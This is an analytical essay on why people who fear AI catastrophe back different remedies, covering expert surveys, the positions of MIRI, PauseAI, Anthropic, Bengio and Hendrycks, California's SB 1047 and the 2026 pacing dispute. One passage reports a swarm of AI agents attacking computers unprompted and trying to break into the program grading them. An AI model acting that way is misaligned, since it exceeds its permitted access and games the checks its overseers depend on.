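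Respondents could also choose up to three of 14 sub-fields as most in need of significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents. If everyone had chosen three at random, about 21% would have chosen each sub-field.

These people were judging where extra resources would help most, so the result does not show that 85% of them had given up on a technical fix. Someone can think technical research is essential but already has plenty of resources. One respondent explained that their answers favoured whatever seemed most neglected. Another thought a slowdown or pause should have been its own category, and would have given it "much more". They accepted that a pause would be hard to achieve, but thought the fragility of the alternatives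 outweighed that difficulty. In the formula, this means accepting a low *s* because the other remedies would leave too much risk. Since a pause was not on the list, the survey cannot show how many others agreed.

The organisers compared timelines with both risk estimates and priorities, but they did not publish a comparison of risk estimates with priorities, which would show whether diagnosis predicts remedy. Readers cannot work out that relationship from the published comparisons. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.25 between the expected year and the risk). If the expected year also correlated at −0.4 with wanting more resources for misaligned AI, the correlation between risk and that priority could be anything from −0.79 to 0.99.

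One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular cluster of views. The reading list also included memos in which influential members of that cluster promoted work on human takeover. The critic thought the cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Others noted that the best-known advocates of a pause might be missing, and that people who think AGI is far away are unlikely to become AI safety leaders.

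The organisers accepted that the group was selected for its focus on existential risk and that some people had answered after seeing the agenda and the memos. But they said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. They also said the survey had left them with an impression of widely differing views.

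If the invitations and memos made attendees more alike, that casts more doubt on their agreements than on their disagreements. Support for work on human takeover may then be lower among safety specialists as a whole than among attendees. But attendees still disagreed about misaligned AI, even though the same effect should have hidden some disputes. A representative sample of everyone who works on existential risk, including pause campaigners, would probably disagree more.

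### Fifty practices that nearly everyone approved

Three years earlier, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) had found broad agreement on remedies among experts in much the same field. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. The respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. 98% agreed with each of seven practices, including outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities.

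If 85% of respondents support a practice, two picked at random would give the same verdict (agree or not agree) about 75% of the time. Part of this consensus comes from the format, because respondents could approve one practice without giving up another. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. The statements did not say how or when companies should carry out a practice, so one respondent could have been thinking of next year and another of the last months before AGI.

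Respondents strongly agreed that companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", averaging 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. The wording is broad enough that someone who wants a pause now and someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away could both agree with it. Respondents agreed less, averaging 0.6, that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, a limit that would apply whatever the companies' tests found. That statement also drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%.

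All 50 statements were also about what companies should do. Respondents were not asked whether governments should force companies to do these things, so supporters and opponents of binding regulation could give identical answers.

Respondents suggested 50 practices that were missing from the list. Two people proposed a merge-and-assist clause (an agreement to help another project instead of competing with it), two proposed an internal review board, and only one person proposed each of the others. Some variety was inevitable because respondents had no reason to repeat what was already on the list, but they did not share a single idea of what was missing.

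No one has asked these specialists to both rate the 50 practices and choose among them, so how much of their consensus comes from the survey format is unknown. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a panel of 272 experts to do both for AI risks. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, on a broad definition that included losses above $100 billion. Their choices of top three concerns varied widely. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of the lists, about twice the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random. Specialists' choices among remedies might vary in the same way.

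Schuett and colleagues did not ask for risk estimates, and even if they had, their results could not have shown a strong link between those estimates and support for remedies. If half of the respondents had rated the risk high and half low, and the 2% who did not endorse outside audits had all been in the low half, the correlation would still have been only 0.14. Support for audits varied too little to produce a stronger correlation, a problem known as range restriction.

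### Could a strong link look weak?

The usual reason to expect a weak correlation between diagnosis and remedy among specialists is range restriction, meaning that their assessments of the risk vary little. In the American public, perceived risk correlated with support for slowing AI at 0.60. Among Summit attendees, the correlation could be much lower even if worry affected them in the same way, because none of them considered the danger negligible. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 42% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of less than 5%.

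For example, 45% of the researchers who put the risk at 5% or more might have favored slower progress, compared with 20% of those who put it lower, which would roughly match the overall figure of 34.7%. The correlation between group and preference would then be 0.26. The same grouping could not predict preferences at the Summit, because everyone there was in the upper group.

However, the Summit estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The standard deviation was 23 points when AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 about extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances. The standard correction for range restriction depends on the ratio of these two standard deviations, so it would have almost no effect here.

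Whether range restriction matters at the Summit therefore depends on which differences in risk estimates affect people's choices. In the earlier worked example, Person A's preferred remedy stopped depending on her risk estimate above about 6%. If attendees reason as she does, those who say 14% and those who say 50% have no reason to choose differently, and a weak correlation at the Summit would be compatible with a strong one in the public. But if support for drastic remedies keeps rising with risk estimates, the estimates in the Summit sample varied enough to reveal it. A weak correlation would then mean that specialists' choices depend more on other beliefs, such as what politicians will accept.

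Risk estimates are also noisy. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Other researchers were asked for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI systems, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Noise weakens correlations. If stable opinion accounted for only 60% of the variance in each of two answers, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.36. The public's answers are surely noisy too, so noise is a reason to distrust a weak correlation in any group, but it does not explain why the correlation would be weaker among specialists.

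Surveys can also ask people how the risk compares with what they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals it surveyed think the risk of an AI catastrophe equals or exceeds what they would accept to keep seeking world leadership in AI. Such answers depend on people's values as well as their forecasts, so they should predict choice of remedy better than probability estimates alone. But they don't show whether someone who finds the risk too high would rather slow down or spend more on safety.

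### Reasons given in interviews

Interviews can link a person's view of the danger to what they do about it. In September 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes several who gave high estimates of the danger and responded to it in different ways.

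Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop unilaterally.

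Nanda's reason is a forecast about a technical fix, and Irving's is a forecast about whether one company's restraint would help. Neither forecast follows from their probability estimates. If they swapped estimates but kept their forecasts, Nanda would still have a reason to stay and Irving would still think that companies could stop on their own.

Their reasons may not be the whole explanation. Current employees of AI companies have an interest in believing their work helps, and former employees in believing they were right to leave. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

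*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a more systematic set of interviews on a narrower subject, AI systems that do AI research. The interviewers asked 25 leading researchers from companies and universities about milestones, the possibility of an intelligence explosion (in which each AI system builds a better one faster than the last), ways to reduce the risk, governance, and red lines that developers should not cross. Because the same people gave forecasts, proposals and reasons, a researcher could check whether those who expect an explosion propose the same red lines. Twenty-five people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but enough to identify other beliefs that a larger survey should measure.

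## Policy disputes among people who share the diagnosis

People who warn about AI in public usually explain why they prefer one remedy to another, so readers can look for the belief that divides them. But they are not a representative sample of people worried about AI, because reporters quote them partly for their disagreements. The list of famous disputes would look much the same whether 5% or 95% of worried people disagreed about remedies, so it cannot be used to estimate how common agreement is.

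### Five positions

The people and groups below have all said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). PauseAI is a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

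| | Stated danger | Remedy | Reason for preferring it | Main point of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI | Superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone | An international ban, with monitoring of AI chips | Researchers will not solve alignment in time, and one builder anywhere is enough to cause the disaster | Whether alignment is solvable in time |
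| PauseAI | Loss of control and misuse of very capable systems | A treaty that halts development until builders can show their systems are safe | A company or country that stops alone fears that others will overtake it | Whether a halt can be verified |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | Keep building, at a coordinated pace | A halt would forgo large benefits and could let authoritarian states build AI first | The value of AI's benefits, and what a rival would do |
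| Bengio | AI agents with goals of their own, and people who use AI to seize power | AI systems without goals, alongside binding regulation | A safer design could deliver many of the benefits, but companies will not all adopt it by choice | Fear of concentrated power |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Loss of control, terrorism, and one state's bid for dominance | Deterrence between states, with controls on chips | Rival states would not keep to a moratorium | What a rival would do |

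Yudkowsky and Soares base their remedy on a forecast about technical work. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the view he associates with Yudkowsky, that builders would have to hit a very precise target on their first attempt while avoiding a long list of fatal mistakes. Some companies hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research for them. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote in 2022 that the two men disagreed with OpenAI's version of this plan, though they praised the company for publishing one. If they are right, even a careful company's superintelligence would kill everyone, so it hardly matters which company is ahead.

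Yudkowsky and Soares agreed on both the danger and the remedy, but only Soares signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Mowshowitz reports in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Yudkowsky called the letter a step in the right direction but refused to sign because six months was far too short. In *Time*, Yudkowsky instead asked for an indefinite worldwide halt, which he said governments should be willing to enforce by bombing data centres that break it. Soares signed even though he also thought the letter too weak and endorsed Yudkowsky's article. A researcher who used signatures to measure support for a pause would have counted Yudkowsky as an opponent.

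In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and the right choices can make it very small. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

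The benefits he has in mind are largely medical. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In Jones's model, medical gains like these can greatly raise the risk a person should accept.

Bengio attributes much of the danger to agency, meaning an AI system's ability to pursue goals by acting in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and answers questions with probabilities, but has no goals. It could also guard an agent built by someone else, by estimating the chance that each action the agent proposes will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

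A technical fix of this kind would not settle who controls the technology. A system that reliably obeys its owners is more useful to an owner who wants to seize power, so solving alignment could increase the risk of a power grab. This gives Bengio a reason to want regulation even if his design works.

PauseAI and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, disagree about whether states would keep to a pause. PauseAI wants an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and argues that governments could enforce a pause by tracking the specialised chips that large training runs need. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that militaries want the abilities a pause would forbid, and that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. It proposes instead that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance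 through AI, with cyberattacks at first and with strikes on data centres if necessary.

Deterrence also requires monitoring, since no state can sabotage a project it doesn't know about, but the standard of proof is lower. A state can sabotage a rival based on its own spies' reports, whereas a treaty needs evidence that the other signatories will accept. Yudkowsky's ban and this form of deterrence both ultimately rely on a threat to destroy data centres, but Yudkowsky would use it to stop everyone, while Hendrycks and his co-authors would use it to stop any one state from getting far ahead.

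### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, was specific enough to divide people who had given similar warnings about AI. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from events such as cyberattacks on infrastructure.

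Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent computer scientists who had warned of extinction, supported the bill. The political arm of Hendrycks's centre co-sponsored it. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI would have had to comply. OpenAI opposed it, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war a year earlier. The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

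Anthropic took a position between the two. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, and objected to letting officials enforce detailed precautions before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted many of its changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, though Anthropic was not certain. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes this as opposing the bill and then dragging out a hedged statement of support.

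These objections did not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI objected to regulation by a state government. Anthropic objected to enforcement before harm occurs, and its reason was partly about trust in government, since officials can enforce precautions well only if they know which ones work. Anthropic preferred deterrence through liability after harm occurs, but this is weak in the worst case because nobody would survive an extinction to sue the company.

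Some of the bill's best-known opponents, such as the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, did not expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Their opposition is what one would expect if people's views on the risk were strongly linked to their views on remedies, so it is not evidence that people worried about AI risk disagree about policy.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

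| Duty of developers, or provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plans for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Hire outside auditors | Yes | No |
| Keep the ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

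California kept the disclosure requirements and dropped the requirement that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which Mowshowitz's *AI #170* describes as a variation on the California and New York laws that adds third-party audits. This put audits back in legislation within two years of the veto.

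### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if rivals carry on, a pause by one company may hardly reduce the risk and may leave less careful developers in front.

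The group StopTheRace.ai tried to meet that objection. In March it protested outside AI companies' offices and asked each to promise to stop if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally accepted something like this in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy contained no explicit commitment. Because the promise would lapse if any rival kept going, fear of such a rival cannot explain reluctance to make it. Doubts about verification could, as could a belief that even a universal pause would sacrifice too much.

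Amodei's preferred remedy became stricter during the year. In January he wanted legislation to start with transparency (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also criticised "doomerism", which for him included calls for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this a caricature of people more worried than Amodei and complained that it narrowed the range of actions readers would consider. Amodei argued in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments should be able to intervene when a company deploys a system that poses significant risks. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down.

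He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

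Both reasons are changes to his diagnosis. But Amodei also gave a reason for having seen little sense in a pause in 2023, and it concerns the remedy. The models of that time could not significantly deceive or manipulate people, so he thought researchers would have learned as little about alignment as someone studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In terms of Bostrom's formula for the best delay, he thinks *r*, the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, was close to zero in 2023 and has since risen. Someone who agreed with Amodei about the danger throughout could still have wanted a pause in 2023 if they expected researchers to make better use of the time.

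Amodei's plan for pacing AI development has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal permission from governments where necessary. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

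### What the replies agreed to

The heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within days, but they did not all support the same remedy. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Altman accepted the outside evaluators. Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then called research itself unlikely to slow, though he said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would do little about Amodei's first worry, because the AI systems that speed up AI research are used inside the companies.

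Governments were less welcoming of the plan. President Trump called fear of AI a hoax. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, argues that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and, at the same time, to widen its lead over China through chip controls and tighter security. It draws on a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the result depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how certain the players are that the prize exists. In some cases both players pause, and in others both race. In others still, both would like to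 pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up.

Amodei's use of export controls makes most sense in the last case, because they make it harder for China to catch up during an American slowdown. But in the model, the sprint ends when the player behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence of accidents with China could do more for a slowdown than export controls. Someone can therefore accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still reject his use of export controls.

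Verification is another weakness. *The New Indian Express* recalls that the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a more capable model looks like one answering users' questions. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed one measure in November, under which companies would publish how their models' perplexity changes over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Publishing it would show progress in early training, but a model can also become more dangerous through later training or better tools.

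### Should a worried company stop alone?

The most detailed dispute was among people who fear extinction and would like a global pause, but disagreed about what companies and their employees should do without one. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, criticised a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). By his account, its supporters want worried companies to stop and worried employees to quit, whether or not anyone else follows.

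Mowshowitz sets out Alexander's argument before disagreeing with it. Alexander considers a global pause the best plan but unlikely. His fallback is for the companies that care most about alignment to stay ahead, stop just before their systems become truly dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. The fallback gets worse if those companies stop now or lose their most worried employees. Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25% and gave a very good version of the fallback at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

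Invented figures show how much depends on that forecast. Suppose that a campaign to stop unilaterally raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to 15%, that a pause leaves a 5% risk, and that the careful companies lose one-fifteenth of their chance of success because of the campaign.

| Careful companies' chance of success, before the campaign | Total risk without the campaign | Total risk with it |
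|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23% | 26% |
| 10% | 82% | 78% |

Someone who is optimistic about the fallback should oppose the campaign, and someone who is pessimistic about it should support the campaign, even though both want a global pause and expect the same political effects. They also disagree about how dangerous the world currently is, but only because they disagree about how well a remedy would work. A survey question about total risk would not show this.

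People who give similar estimates of the risk can also disagree about policy. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, the same figure as Alexander's, though they may have meant different outcomes. Alexander wants a global pause if one is achievable, while Amodei calls a pause undesirable.

Some of the disagreement was moral. Mowshowitz says that anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback on different grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way, whereas any company that believes it is the good one can use Alexander's argument to go faster. In practice,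 he says, the plan is much the same as openly seeking national dominance. His objection would still apply even if the fallback were proven to have good odds, so learning more about the risk need not settle it.

Geoffrey Irving, a researcher Palisade interviewed, thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) proposes that one company unilaterally stop its frontier training and move staff to alignment and products. If others do not follow, the company would resume training, having lost only part of its lead. Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise a pause conditional on what others do. To keep such a promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do.

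The practical gap may be smaller than the argument suggests. Mowshowitz points out that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, and that hardly anyone rejects every fallback. These writers would mostly agree about a global pause but disagree about what to do without one.

### From promises to proposed law

By October the White House had signed an accord with the leading companies. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that it let them meet to agree on safety standards. Later that month, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz describes it as similar to, but weaker than, another proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

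On 30 November Amodei published his second essay. He asked for a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the overall pace of frontier AI. Anthropic also delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei had said that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. A few hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

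Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the proposed law. He agreed with Amodei that states should remain free to go further than a federal law, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. But he said Amodei had asserted without argument that careful work can make the risks very small, and he thought even Anthropic's best practices were woefully inadequate. Both men want this law now, but they would probably disagree about what to do if companies obeyed it and the next generation of models still looked dangerous.

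### Beliefs or interests?

A person's employer may explain which remedy they favor better than their stated beliefs do. On SB 1047, the professors who had warned of catastrophe supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic hedged. But Musk, who runs xAI, also supported it, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Newsom to sign it.

The explanation applies to the pacing dispute too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development. Limiting the pace makes it harder for others to overtake the leader, and a rich company can afford auditors and large safety teams more easily than a new one. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial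 advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

Anthropic's conduct fits more than one explanation. On 5 November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. A company might do that because it wanted credit for caution without giving anything up, or because it sincerely believed it should not slow down alone. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced its training delay eleven days later, when it already had the investors' money. But the delay still carried a risk for the company, because investors can sell their shares.

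Self-interest may help explain Musk's support for Amodei's call, since his company sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes. It explains Altman's support less easily. He said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because a listing would be "ill-advised" given concerns about safety, and that decision delayed a large financial gain. However, a company can have other reasons to put off a listing.

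Non-profits have interests too. Campaign groups need donors who favour a pause, and Bengio's laboratory does the kind of research he recommends. MIRI's position is harder to explain by interest. After about two decades of alignment research, it had a strong interest in recommending more of it. Yet in 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

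People's interests can also influence their choice of remedy by shaping their beliefs. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* distinguishes people who sincerely try to build superintelligence safely from people who want status and persuade themselves that they must build it first. According to the post, the sincere ones absorb the others' reluctance to support a halt because both groups belong to the same communities. Their honestly reported beliefs would then predict their remedy, but their workplace would have shaped both. Mowshowitz suggests something similar about Amodei, whose strategy makes sense only if careful work can make AI safe enough. Selection could also produce this pattern, if the people who apply for the jobs already believe in a technical fix.

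Researchers could separate these explanations by following people as they change jobs. If employees' views on a pause change before they leave a company, their beliefs probably prompted the move. If their views change afterwards while their risk estimates stay the same, the new job probably changed their views. Researchers could test the effect of money separately. Employees who joined just before a steep rise in the share price have much more money in company shares than similar colleagues who joined just after it. If the two groups gave the same risk estimates in an anonymous survey but the richer group was more opposed to a pause, financial interest would be a likely cause. Some people also choose to remove that interest. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that Jacob Coxon, a scientist who resigned from Anthropic in September over fears that companies may lose control of AI, has pledged to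 donate his shares.

The most useful evidence of whether a company is sincere or mainly wants good publicity is behaviour that is much more likely in one case than the other. Suppose an observer thinks both equally likely. If a sincere company would delay training by six weeks 60% of the time and the other kind 40% of the time, seeing the delay should raise the observer's confidence in the company's sincerity only from 50% to 60%. If a sincere company would stop training for a year 10% of the time and the other kind 1% of the time, seeing it stop should raise that confidence from 50% to 91%.

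Private lobbying is also informative because it earns no public credit. The leaked draft fits self-interest if its weaker clauses are the ones that, in stronger form, would have burdened Anthropic most, and it fits Amodei's stated beliefs if they are the ones Congress was least likely to pass.

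## Letters and joint statements signed for different reasons

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still back the same remedy. In the worked example, B and D did so although their risk estimates differed by a factor of four. Open letters are a good place to look for real cases because every signatory endorses the same words. But signatories seldom have to explain why they signed, so someone has to ask them.

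In spring 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned early signatories of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the letter, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that most respondents neither expected a pause nor foresaw the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about.

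### Why early signatories backed a pause

Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, who came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some thought a pause was the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong.

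They signed because they expected the letter to do some good even if it didn't lead to a moratorium. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, who studies the ethics of robots, wanted to get regulators' attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew the public's attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed. In the formula for comparing remedies, *c* is the harm done by attempting a remedy. These signatories thought the attempt would do good, which makes *c* negative, so they could support it while giving it almost no chance of success.

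The signatories' worries varied as much as their hopes. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about extinction. Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger" and feared phishing, cognitive and economic polarisation, and the loss of white-collar jobs. Winfield was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators in poorer countries. Reiner thought that a few companies were already more powerful than most small states.

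The contributors largely agreed about the cause of the problem but not about what it would lead to. All of them thought companies were developing AI too fast. Many blamed competition more than bad intentions, and nearly all were afraid because nobody understands how the models work.

They agreed even less about what should happen next. None of them would have left AI entirely to the free market. But Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted OpenAI and other companies only to open their training data and methods to scrutiny, not to stop their work. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), wanted strong rules for industry that would leave research alone. Vardi and Phillip Isola of MIT raised the idea of regulating advanced AI like nuclear and biological weapons. Koppel thought that nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4,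 and that even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to try. Perilli would have strongly opposed a bill that satisfied Koppel, although both had signed the same letter.

The study is a class paper without peer review, although the interviewees read and approved the account of their own views. One of the people it quotes, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed. Only about a quarter of those contacted took part, and Struckman and Kupiec report only that "a large majority" of them did not foresee an apocalypse. If that majority was 30 of the 37 participants, the share of doubters among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 21%, if all 106 people who did not reply foresaw an apocalypse, to 95%, if none of them did.

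The study also has no comparison group of people who refused to sign, so it can't show whether fear of catastrophe made people more likely to sign. A diagnosis can predict support for a measure even when most of the measure's supporters don't share the diagnosis. For example, if 20 of 100 signatories feared extinction, and 5 of 100 people who refused to sign did, then 80% of the fearful people signed (20 of 25), compared with 46% of the others (80 of 175).

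### How four public texts divide diagnosis from remedy

The organisers of a letter can decide how much signatories have to agree on. Four well-known texts on AI made different choices.

| Text | Danger | Request | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that replace people, loss of control | A halt of at least six months, then rules and safety research | How to measure a model's power, and what to do if six months is too short |
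| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Who should do what, and when |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None in the text itself | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Who judges the conditions and who enforces the ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI research that speeds up beyond human understanding or control | US support for building the tools to slow AI down | Whether and when to use the tools |

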